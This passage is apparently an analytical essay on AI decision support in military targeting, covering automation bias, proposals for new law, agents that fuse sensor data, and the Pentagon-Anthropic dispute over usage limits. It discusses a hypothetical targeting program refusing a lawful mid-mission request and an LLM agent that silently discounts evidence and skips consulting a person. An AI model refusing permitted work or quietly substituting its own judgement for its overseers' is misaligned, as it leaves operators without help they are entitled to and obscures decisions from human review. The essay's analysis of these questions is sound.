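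Kahn and Horowitz stress training more than any other remedy, and their survey gives it some support, since West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than comparable civilians. But the content of the training matters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) linked trust in AI to background knowledge in a pattern that resembles the overconfidence of beginners, so a short course might make an officer worse at judging when to trust AI. Training can also instil bad habits, as CSET's account of the Army's Patriot air defence system shows. In 2003, Patriot crews twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Army had made automatic engagement the default and trained crews through rote drills, so in some cases operators confirmed attacks on tracks that the system had mislabelled.

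Testing has similar problems. Ding describes a Patriot fault that made tracking less precise after long continuous use. Specialists had written a patch but didn't hurry to release it because they assumed that no crew would run the computer that long without restarting it. With language models, the distance between developer and user may be greater. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), frontier AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover international law or military decision support.

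The governments that say existing law is enough have not always worked out what it requires of AI. Sari and Evans found that the law and ethics section of the British ministry's main guidance has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The companies that build the systems have no duty of their own to make them comply with the law of armed conflict. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that armed forces and their suppliers have often sidelined testing for speed. They also note that Maven began as a video analysis tool and that its operators later used it for targeting, so a legal review of the original use would not have covered targeting.

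### Time and understanding

Critics object that all these duties assume a commander who has time to think and some grasp of the evidence, and that AI may take away both. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that opaque systems and automation bias weaken the judgement that legal compliance depends on. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* grants that AI can support judgement, but expects judgement to become a matter of procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and argues that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it made things worse by carrying the fault into operations faster and leaving fewer chances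 to catch it.

Defenders can answer that the law already forbids this. A headquarters that chooses when to attack must be more certain than a patrol returning fire in an ambush, and if it still has doubts about a building, it must presume that the building is in civilian use. An army cannot use a shortage of time it created as an excuse. Sari and Evans admit that reviewing every output by hand would slow targeting to human speed and might defeat the purpose of having the system. They propose assuring the system's reliability in advance, so that its users can trust it as a pilot trusts an altimeter that someone else has calibrated.

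This answer works for factual questions, such as how many people are in a building, but much less well for proportionality. For those judgments, Sari and Evans themselves require the commander to understand, review and accept the machine's exact reasoning, unless the commander has reason for absolute confidence in it. This review takes time, and a test carried out a year earlier cannot replace it.

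AI can also give staff more time to decide. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew longer to consider, an advantage the Vincennes lost by operating so close to an airfield. But a headquarters that saves two hours on the bakery file can use them for another drone flight or for forty more files. Existing law permits it to take on the extra files as long as staff verify every target properly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) raises this problem in asking how decision support expands the scale and speed of attacks on lawful targets. Commanders assess proportionality one attack at a time, so a hundred strikes, each expected to kill two civilians, could all be lawful and together kill two hundred. A defender of existing law can say that limiting the total is a matter for policy. Existing law would then be enough to judge each strike, but it would not limit the total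 harm a faster campaign does to a town.

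## The view that AI-supported targeting needs new binding rules

One argument for binding international rules is that if only policy limits the total harm of a faster campaign, a government can drop the limit when it becomes inconvenient. Another is that existing legal tests may stop protecting people once commanders apply them to a stream of machine recommendations. Critics of AI-supported targeting largely share this second worry, but only some ask for new law.

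### Who asks for new law

The clearest call for new rules comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) say explicitly that additional rules are needed, and they want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place.

Human Rights Watch also wants a moratorium, starting now, during which armies would not base their choice of targets on AI of any kind, generative models included. It is more cautious about new law, asking states to clarify how existing rules apply and identify where new ones may be needed. In a joint statement of June 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International and many other groups call on states and companies to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. According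 to CADE's news summary, *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, the signatories reject the idea that technical safeguards alone could make such systems safe in current conflicts.

The ICRC treats autonomous weapons and decision-support software differently. In August 2026 it joined the United Nations in renewing a call for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). For decision support, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers sixteen preliminary recommendations and doesn't demand a treaty, though it allows for new legal instruments "where necessary". The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may reduce civilian harm. A few of its recommendations are outright prohibitions, such as one on using this software in nuclear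 command and control.

Academic lawyers mostly don't call for a treaty either. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators, armed forces and engineers to look beyond autonomous weapons. Dorsey's policy note for HCSS recommends training, safeguards for proportionality judgements and wider international talks. Assaad and Dorsey want existing legal duties built into a system from the first plans onwards, and want armies to reject any system that cannot support lawful use. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, attacks the value of human approval more sharply than any of them but doesn't advocate a ban.

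### From a recommendation to a lower standard

Supporters of new binding rules start with the information that reaches the commander. Woodcock and Dorsey's Opinio Juris essay describes a "choice architecture" in which people approve the software's results more often than they question the underlying intelligence. Dorsey's HCSS note adds anchoring bias, the tendency of a first number to influence later estimates. If the program predicts no civilian deaths in a strike on a bakery and an analyst then mentions night workers, the commander may raise the estimate to one or two, whereas a commander who had started without a number might have sent a drone to check.

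Some AI errors are hard to notice because the user makes the same mistake. Greipl, a researcher in Geneva, gives an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a civilian with a disability, because few such people appeared in its training data. If an officer using the software also finds the person's movements suspicious, the output will seem to confirm that suspicion.

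Volume and opacity then make it harder to check the recommendation. Opinio Juris cites an American ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, eight times the rate that the European general in RUSI's study had in mind. Human Rights Watch distinguishes several sources of opacity, and all of them could affect the bakery file. The colonel may be unable to follow the model's reasoning, may not know which data went in, and may not see how the antenna detector and the radio classifier affected each other. The supplier may treat the details as a trade secret, or nobody may have written them down. New rules could do a lot to reduce secrecy and improve documentation, but they couldn't make a neural network's reasoning readable. The ICRC also warns that errors can cascade when several systems feed one decision. At the bakery, one wrong assumption about night work affected the casualty estimate,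 which in turn affected the proposed hour of attack.

Approval at the end of this process may be what Villar calls a "nominal input". The law requires people who plan or decide on an attack to assess its lawfulness in the circumstances, and a signature shows only that somebody agreed. Villar distinguishes tools that display information, which leave this assessment to the user, from tools that generate target profiles, which Villar says remove the context a person needs to judge. That claim is too strong in general, since the colonel may also use a nomination to decide where to send a drone for the missing context.

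Outsiders could partly test whether approval is nominal by looking at how often nominations are rejected. In the earlier example, 199 of the program's 289 nominations were wrong, so a validation board that checked them properly would reject about two in three. If the board approved nearly all of them, its approval would be very little evidence that a nomination was correct. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* criticizes the limited transparency about how often people reject the recommendations of the systems reportedly used in Gaza.

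An approval given without due care can be worse than none, because it reassures people. Villar argues that the public regards force as legitimate when it believes that soldiers take due care, and that a human approver creates this impression whether or not anyone took care. Villar also treats armies' adoption of decision-support software as an attempt to win that legitimacy, but offers no evidence of this motive, and armies could want the software for its speed alone. Whatever the motive, the approval can still reassure the public. After a strike on the bakery, a spokesman could truthfully say that an officer had reviewed and approved the target.

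The last step in the argument is that the standards set by the law's open terms could fall without any state amending a treaty. A court or inquiry judges a commander against what a reasonable commander would have done in similar circumstances, and precautions need only be feasible. If every headquarters spends fifteen seconds on a file, that can begin to look like normal practice. Opinio Juris describes this as an implicit recalibration of what counts as feasible or excessive, and Human Rights Watch fears that civilian protection "drifts downwards" in this way. Commanders who rarely make these judgements unaided may also get worse at them, which could lower the "reasonable commander" standard. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) similarly argues that military AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical.

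This drift is a prediction about how lawyers and commanders will behave, and none of these works cites a judgment that has lowered the standard. The standard could also rise. Once an army has a tool that detects people arriving for a night shift, checking for them becomes practicable, and a commander who leaves the tool switched off can less easily claim to have done everything feasible. Whether the standard rises or falls probably depends on whether armies buy such tools and whether anyone examines their strikes afterwards.

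### What the proposed rules would change

Everyone in this debate wants to stop commanders from attacking solely because of an AI output, but the wording of that rule matters. The ICRC would forbid using AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. The colonel could still give the 0.91 score great weight, provided that staff had checked it against all other reasonably available intelligence. Guyot and Moyes would forbid AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. The score could then prompt an investigation, but the case for bombing would have to rest mainly on other evidence. "Primary" is hard to measure, but one rough test would be to delete the score and ask whether the rest of the file still justified the strike. Here it wouldn't, because a rooftop antenna and some motorcycles are not enough evidence. The moratorium that Human Rights Watch wants would probably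 prevent the nomination from reaching the colonel at all.

None of the proposals for minimum verification sets a number of minutes. Human Rights Watch would limit speed and scale to what users can mentally handle. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing the process at certain points to leave time for thought. If an army required ten minutes for each file, the colonel could approve six an hour and would have to leave the rest of the forty. But the colonel would learn nothing about the flour by spending ten minutes on the same file. Greipl also doubts that time limits would be enough, because people keep their assumptions when given more time. A useful minimum would therefore have to include a new source of evidence, such as the drone flight.

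A rule about use would also cover a problem that reviews before purchase can miss. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, the systems reportedly used by Israel, could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, because the problem is less their design than how people use them. The ICRC tries to connect review and use by limiting software to the tasks and settings in which developers have tested it, repeating the tests when the use changes, and suspending a system when reviews of actual strikes reveal a serious fault.

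Traceable records would show afterwards how a nomination became an attack. For the bakery, they would preserve the program's version, its cut-off, the age of each input, and the time each person spent on the file. The ICRC wants users to see some of this information beforehand, including how up to date the data are and how much weight the program gave them. That could matter more than the records, because a colonel who saw that nearly all of the 0.91 came from the antenna would know what to ask about.

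Disclosure would let people outside the army see part of that record. Guyot and Moyes want states to reveal which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. Armies will object that an enemy could use the details to deceive the software, and they will be right about some details. The objection is weaker for yearly totals of nominations, rejections and civilian deaths, because an enemy could not learn from them how the program recognises a command post.

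The proposals on personal data are the most novel and least developed. Guyot and Moyes would give people a right to keep their data out of these systems and require companies to protect it. Human Rights Watch would exclude data gathered in breach of human rights or used outside its stated legitimate purpose. If the program had learned the riders' movements from a food delivery app, either rule could exclude that data.

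A baker in an occupied town probably couldn't enforce such a right against a foreign army, and an enemy officer could probably claim it too. The rule would have more effect on the company that holds the data. It might also leave the bakers less protected. The ICRC wants the data behind these systems to cover where civilians are and how they move, and phone records might reveal that people arrive at the bakery at two in the morning. A rule could let armies use such data to estimate civilian presence but not to nominate targets, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that an army was complying.

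### Can anyone define and inspect the software?

A treaty has to state what it covers. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that decision support ranges from supply planning to target selection, and that its boundary with autonomous weapons can blur in use. They describe three options for states. Adding decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons would draw on a decade of expertise, but would either cover only a small part of the software or give the talks too much to address. A separate process could cover more, but it would take time and might produce contradictory rules. If states take no specific approach, they keep their flexibility but will probably end up with general language.

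Supporters of new rules can address the problem of definition by describing what the software does. Guyot and Moyes address systems that process data to "generate, identify or recommend targets for possible attack", which includes the bakery program but not one that orders spare parts. Some cases are still borderline. A map that colours buildings with new antennas red does not name any of them as targets, but the colonel will look at the red ones first. A rule about what evidence an attack may be based on avoids some of this difficulty because it applies however the software is classified.

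Inspection is harder. Satellites can help count missile silos, but outsiders cannot tell which program produced a target list, and an update can change that program overnight. Nobody inspects armies in advance for compliance with distinction either, and the law of war relies heavily on training, military discipline and investigation after the event. A ban on AI as the primary basis for attacks could rely on the same methods, but only if the evidence survives and somebody other than the accused army can see it. The ban would therefore mean little without the duties on records and disclosure.

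### If the major powers stay out

The talks on autonomous weapons give little reason to expect that the leading military powers would join a binding treaty on AI-supported targeting. On 29 October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, but the Geneva conference three weeks later produced no mandate for a treaty. The European Union's AI Act doesn't fill the gap for decision support either, because it leaves military targeting to humanitarian law and the rules of member states (Centre for Future Generations, 2026).

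In a briefing written before the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that starting negotiations matters more than where they happen, and that states shouldn't let opponents block them. Willing states could negotiate rules for decision support on their own, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty binds only its members, though it can also influence their allies and suppliers. However, several members that border Russia have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty, and a government that fears invasion may be just as reluctant to give up a faster targeting system that its likely enemy keeps.

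### Does existing law already demand this?

Advocates of new rules supply much of the evidence for the objection that another treaty would only repeat duties that hasty commanders already ignore. Human Rights Watch agrees with defenders of existing law that an army cannot use a shortage of time it created as an excuse. The ICRC interprets the existing duty of legal review as covering software that influences how forces use weapons.

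Some of the proposals would still change the law. The rules on precautions don't oblige an army to publish its rejection rate, and they don't give a delivery rider a say over location data. The ban on relying mainly on AI would also be new. The rule that Guyot and Moyes propose would prohibit the reliance that Sari and Evans consider lawful, even if the system had excellent test results.

That could lead to more deaths if the program really made fewer mistakes than the analysts. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered, and that the pattern so far is more attacks with little human evaluation. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the armies that want the software, but it doesn't show which method is safer, because that requires comparing the results with what the same army would have done without AI.

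The better case for new law rests on the drift described above. A commander can stretch the meaning of "feasible" a little each month without anyone noticing. A duty to obtain a second source before bombing a building would be harder to stretch, because it is either met or not. National policy could impose the same duty, but a treaty is harder to leave than a policy is to rescind. President Trump's June memorandum, which rescinded the American guidance on AI casualty estimates, showed how quickly a national safeguard can be removed.

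Fixed rules have the same weakness as casualty thresholds. A colonel who has obtained the required second source may stop asking what it shows. If that source is a drone flight over a bakery at noon, after the bakers have gone home, the file will meet the new rule but still list no expected civilian deaths, even though people work there at other hours.

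## The view that some judgements should not be shaped by machines

Suppose the second source is good. A drone flies over the bakery at two in the morning, the program correctly predicts two deaths, its error rates are low and recent, and the legal adviser confirms that the colonel may strike. Some critics would still object that certain judgements about killing belong to people, and that people can lose such a judgement when software shapes it in advance, even if the software is accurate and a person gives final approval.

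In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make this kind of argument against autonomous weapons, which they oppose even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Advisory software is harder to oppose in this way because a person still decides. Critics therefore have to explain why the steps before the decision matter morally, and some of their explanations could be right even if others are wrong.

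### Numbers where there is no common unit

The American body counts in Vietnam are probably the best-known attempt to measure a war. Dorsey traces today's reliance on numbers in targeting to the same period, when a computerised system scored hamlets for enemy presence and government control. The scores were based on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports. Critics later named the habit of ignoring what can't easily be measured after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for much of the war.

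American forces later developed formal estimates of collateral damage, first for buildings and then for civilian deaths. From 2011 they also used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a limit like the colonel's five expected deaths, above which a commander had to refer a strike to a higher authority. The Pentagon had reportedly dropped the cut-off from doctrine by 2018. Dorsey argues in a policy note for HCSS that such a limit can anchor a commander's judgement, just as a first casualty estimate can. AI extends this reliance on numbers by automating the estimates and presenting a plan as statistically the best, at a speed that discourages argument.

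The moral objection is about what a number leaves out, so it applies even when the number is correct. The colonel's proportionality judgement could be written as a formula in which an attack is excessive when D > k × H, where D is the expected civilian deaths and H is the hours of disruption to the enemy brigade. Accepting two deaths for six hours means that k is at least one third. The same formula then accepts twenty deaths for sixty hours, and it gives the same answer whether the brigade is asleep or about to shell a village. An engineer could add terms for such things but would still have to choose k, which is the moral judgement and can't be measured. If k is built into the software, somebody made that judgement before anyone knew who was in the building.

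Dorsey, drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, adds that the judgement is meant to be difficult because the stakes are so high. On this view, a screen that makes the answer easy removes difficulty that applying the rule was meant to involve.

A defender of numbers can reply that the colonel who approves the strike has accepted some rate of exchange, whether or not it is written down. Writing it down might reveal that an army accepts two deaths for six hours in one town and refuses the same trade in another, perhaps because it values the second town's people more. That is a good reason to use numbers to check a judgement the commander has already formed, but a poor reason to let a program determine that an attack is proportionate. Dorsey's argument is not an objection to software that only counts the bakers, and the HCSS note accepts that some tools can help to protect civilians.

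### How software arranges the choices

A program can affect a judgement without recommending anything. In *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, a doctoral thesis on AI and the law of targeting, Woodcock (2026) argues that commanders may keep the capacity to decide while the software helps to "enable and constrain the choice architectures" in which they decide. A choice architecture is the way a choice is presented to the person making it, including what comes first, what is missing, and how much effort it takes to disagree.

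Woodcock describes three ways in which software arranges choices: it frames information, elicits biases such as excessive trust, and makes the decision feel seamless. The bakery file has already illustrated the first two. Seamlessness comes from speed, complexity and opacity, and from technology that its users stop noticing. In the colonel's case, one screen shows the nomination, the next a bomb, and the next a time of attack. Nothing marks where an estimate of who would die became a decision that their deaths were acceptable. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock argues that commanders need "space to hesitate", so that they can draw on experience, intuition and values. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, similarly argues that friction used to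 force people to pause and reflect.

Woodcock also thinks that the legal categories can change. The interview gives the example of an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs until people discovered that it relied on snow in the background. Those researchers could see the mistake, but staff in a headquarters that has used the bakery program for a year may come to think of a command post as a building with a new antenna and motorcycles outside. The thesis calls this reshaping of categories "statistical normalisation". It may also affect blame, since the law tolerates reasonable mistakes about targets, and an error that no commander could foresee may count as reasonable.

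Leaving out an option is a different problem from excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues could measure how people treat the advice they are given, but such a test would not detect that nobody offered the colonel the option of waiting a week. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and attributes it to institutions. An army that rewards speed and apparent certainty will narrow its commanders' options whatever software it buys. One that treats judgement as a duty can require every file to include the options of waiting, seeking another source of evidence, and not striking. If that diagnosis is right, Woodcock's account is a stronger argument for better screens and slower procedures than for keeping machines out.

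### Davidovic's case against agents that fuse data

Davidovic (2026), a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that better screens would not be enough when the software is an agent built on a large language model. Such an agent combines the model with tools such as databases, sensors and computer code. The model interprets the user's request, plans the steps, uses the tools, examines the results, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. The agent also keeps a record of its earlier actions.

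Armies want such agents for data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Davidovic cites Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril, as software that already does this. There is no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, but she expects armies to build systems that are run by one. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its innovation unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

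In her central example, a commander tells the system that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. Older software could not have accepted this request unless a programmer had anticipated it. She does not state the commander's intention, but the stakes are clearer if the commander wants to strike the trucks that are not carrying the hostage.

The agent first divides the goal into smaller ones: locating the trucks, deciding which sensor reports belong to which truck, and looking for signs of a captive. Because the hostage was wearing blue, "find the hostage" has become "find something blue". Davidovic worries that the agent reinterprets the commander's intent each time it divides a task or reorders its parts.

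Then the agent has to interpret conflicting reports. A radar gives a speed of 45 miles an hour and a camera gives 38. The agent concludes that both are following the same truck with different delays and from different angles. If that is wrong, the commander's picture is missing a truck. Three cameras pick up a little blue on the second truck, while another picks up blue on the fourth. The agent has a record from earlier in the day of tree shade changing a vehicle's apparent colour, so it gives the blue on the fourth truck little weight. An observer without that record could not easily tell whether the agent was right to do so.

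Finally, the agent decides whether to seek more information. It could send a drone for a closer look or consult an analyst, but it does neither because it rates its confidence as high enough. Programmers may have written a rule about when to consult a person, but Davidovic points out that a language model would still interpret that rule.

The commander sees a message that the hostage is probably on the second truck, with a percentage and a short explanation, and approves strikes on the others. If the hostage was on the fourth, the main reason for the death is the weight that the agent gave to one patch of blue. No person chose that weight, and the commander's approval explains very little about the death.

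Davidovic describes the change as a transfer of two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and obligation to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. People disagree about how much judgement a human must exercise over an attack, so she looks for a minimum that everyone could accept. She proposes that human judgement must form a key part of an ordinary explanation of what happened, and of its justification. Data fusion often explains why an army struck one target and not another. She concludes that human judgement no longer meets the minimum if an agent does the fusing, and that armies cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

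She considers three objections. One is that people already exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks that an agent which rewrites its plan as circumstances change puts too much distance between the designers' intentions and the result. Another is that people could supervise the agent. She doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions without a second AI system, and the supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether to strike.

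Finally, most armies would object that a person still approves the target. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out a video that proved his alibi. The officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

The comparison also helps her opponents, because a commander could ask to see the reports that the agent discounted, just as a good prosecutor asks what else the police have. An analyst could check those reports in minutes with a few trucks and a handful of cameras, but nobody could with thousands of sensors. Her conclusion therefore looks stronger for the large battle-management systems that armies want than for the hostage case she uses to explain it.

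Davidovic argues that armies cannot justify using these agents, but she does not propose a ban. She thinks one is unrealistic because armies already use such agents in some forms and other industries use them widely for similar work. She leaves open whether an ideal world would ban them. She proposes that states stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot work, and develop new tests, including tests of people and machines working together. She also wants stronger oversight, with some controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Those limits would depend on whether people want that judgement for safety, responsibility, dignity or the stability of institutions.

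"Unrealistic" is a prediction about what states will agree to, and it doesn't weaken the moral conclusion. A single state that accepted the argument could keep agents out of its own targeting without a treaty. Davidovic's first proposal also conflicts with Dorsey and Woodcock's view. They want to protect the commander's judgement, while she thinks that insisting on it where it has no effect is "window dressing" and distracts from measures that might work.

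### Dignity and moral skill

The argument from human dignity would apply even if the hostage survived and the agent had chosen correctly. It holds that nobody should kill people without first considering them as people whose lives matter and who cannot be replaced. HCSS warns that casualty thresholds can reduce civilians to data points and make their deaths easier to accept. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that a computer analysing an image of a street compares pixels with patterns it has learned and does not see a child or a broom.

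The dignity argument is a serious objection to a weapon that attacks without further approval. Whether it also applies to decision support depends on whether the approving officer thinks about the people who may be killed. A colonel who learns that two people start work at the ovens at two, and hesitates because of them, has given them the consideration that dignity requires, even if a program counted them. Reading only "expected deaths: 2, within limit" does not give them that consideration, but the same would be true if the line appeared on a paper form. The argument is therefore an objection to approving strikes without considering the people at risk, which software makes easier, and not to the software itself.

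The argument about moral skill concerns the officers. Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, largely by making decisions and learning from them. An officer who approves a program's recommendations every night for three years may get little of that practice, and could follow every rule and still be unable to recognise a wrong recommendation.

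Ramos gives an example of such practice from August 2009, when his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in the same place, and he authorised the snipers and machine-gunners to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

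Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they work with AI. Dorsey cites doctors who became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Researchers can check whether a doctor has read a scan correctly, but nobody has a comparable test of how well an officer weighs civilian deaths against a military advantage. A loss of moral skill is therefore plausible but unproven. It would also depend on how officers use the program. An officer who had to write down a judgement before seeing the program's recommendation would at least keep practising.

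Ramos objects only to letting machines make such decisions, not to letting them help. He thinks that software which combined sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. Davidovic's argument makes that distinction hard to maintain, because an agent that combines the reports may already have determined the decision. Ramos's example also poses a difficulty for her, since people did all the combining that day and got it wrong.

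### Which objections survive the replies

Other people and tools have always shaped how commanders see the battlefield. Maps leave things out, intelligence officers choose what to put in the morning briefing, and the captain of the Vincennes heard a false report that the airliner was descending. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as the next step in a line of targeting methods dating back to experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. Some opponents of autonomous weapons concede part of this. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of such weapons, grants that some of the challenges they pose are not new and that human fighters are cognitively and morally flawed.

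This history shows that judgement was not independent before AI, and Dorsey and Woodcock don't claim that it was. Dorsey presents AI as the latest stage of an old habit, and Woodcock says that existing targeting practices already produce such mistakes, which AI then repeats systematically and in a form that is hard to contest. As a reply to them, the history shows that the problem is one of degree. It is a much weaker reply to Davidovic. When a staff officer leaves something out of a briefing, a person's judgement still explains the result, and the commander can ask that person about it. Davidovic objects that with AI there may be no such person, which also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

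Suppose an army's staff would kill a hundred civilians in a campaign on their own, but sixty when guided by AI. The forty people spared and their families would have good reason to prefer the second method, however little thought an officer gave to each decision. If the gain is real, it seems to outweigh the dignity argument as a ground for prohibition, though an army that can have a program count the people at risk and an officer weigh their lives has no excuse for giving up either. No army has published figures showing such a gain. In the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klonowska and Woodcock also question how useful comparisons between people and machines are for the legal analysis of targeting.

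The same reply has mixed success against other arguments. It cannot be used to dismiss the loss of moral skill, because officers who judge badly when the network fails will also cause deaths that belong in the same count. Against Davidovic, it works only for people who wanted human judgement solely because they thought it safer, since those who wanted it for the sake of responsibility or dignity would still have their reason. Comparing how well people and machines follow rules would also miss one kind of restraint. A colonel may spare the bakers even though the law permits the strike, while a program designed to find the best lawful attack would not be built to suggest that.

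The last reply is that the view excludes too much. Taken literally, a rule that machines must not shape judgements about killing would forbid the drone camera that revealed the flour, the damage estimate and the no-strike database. No serious critic wants that, so critics have to say which kinds of shaping are wrong. Woodcock's and Dorsey's concerns suggest a workable distinction between software whose influence an officer can notice and challenge and software whose influence stays hidden. Davidovic limits her conclusion to agents in lethal operations, and it probably would not apply to the bakery program, because a person chose the program's cut-off and could explain the choice.

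Her test still rules out some systems that she might want to keep. An agent that searched the same sensor reports for civilians and recommended delaying a strike would also interpret evidence, set its own sub-goals and decide when to consult a person, and human judgement would explain its results no better than it explains the other agent's. A state that wanted to allow the protective agent and forbid the other would need a further reason, perhaps that the protective agent's mistakes usually only delay a strike, though a delay could also lead to deaths if the brigade attacks at dawn.

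## The view that government may put AI to any lawful use, and the dispute with Anthropic

Supporters of a fourth view think an elected government should decide whether to accept such a delay, because that is a decision about how to fight a war. Legislators write the law, ministers and commanders choose what to do within it, and voters can remove a government whose choices they dislike, but not the company that sells the software or the experts who drafted a voluntary code. They think that if the law permits the colonel to bomb the bakery, a supplier shouldn't be able to forbid using its program to plan the strike.

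Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, presents the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier sells the military something essential and then "reserves control over lawful military uses", because commanders can't be certain what the product will do when they need it.

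Suppose the crew is already flying towards the bakery when an enemy radar switches on. Staff ask the program for a new route, but it refuses because the request involves killing people. The crew could die while somebody rewords the request, whereas a rifle fires even if its maker disapproves of the war.

Supporters also warn against falling behind, because an enemy who finds and strikes command posts faster will kill more soldiers on the slower side and may win the war. Accident reports will not attribute those deaths to caution about AI, so they are easy to overlook when weighing the harm that AI does.

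### The strategy of January 2026

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made this view official policy on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), this means a use of AI has to meet the legal standard that applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI. Internal policies such as Directive 3000.09 still apply.

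The strategy's motto is "speed wins". Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth wants to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification. He also ordered the development of AI agents for "battle management and decision support", the kind of agents that Davidovic opposes.

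The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. This may be true of air defence, where a crew has seconds to act. It is much less convincing when the target is a building that will still be there the next day. The strategy doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it provides no way to test the claim. Officials must report monthly on how fast they deploy these systems and must measure their use and "mission impact", but the public text includes no measure of wrongly nominated targets or civilian deaths.

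The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the fear that a model will refuse to help. A commander would consider a model imperfectly aligned if it refused a lawful request mid-mission. The obvious way to discover such behaviour beforehand is to test the model on realistic missions, which takes time.

### The contract and the deadline

The first big test of the policy involved Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

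The usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits were only written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them. Separately, the company trains its models to decline certain requests, and a model keeps what it learned in training wherever it runs.

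In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the department's three million staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. It kept the one on lethal autonomous warfare because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It kept the one on surveillance because he thought AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

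Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic was trying to insert itself into military operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Pentagon's position, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence of whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

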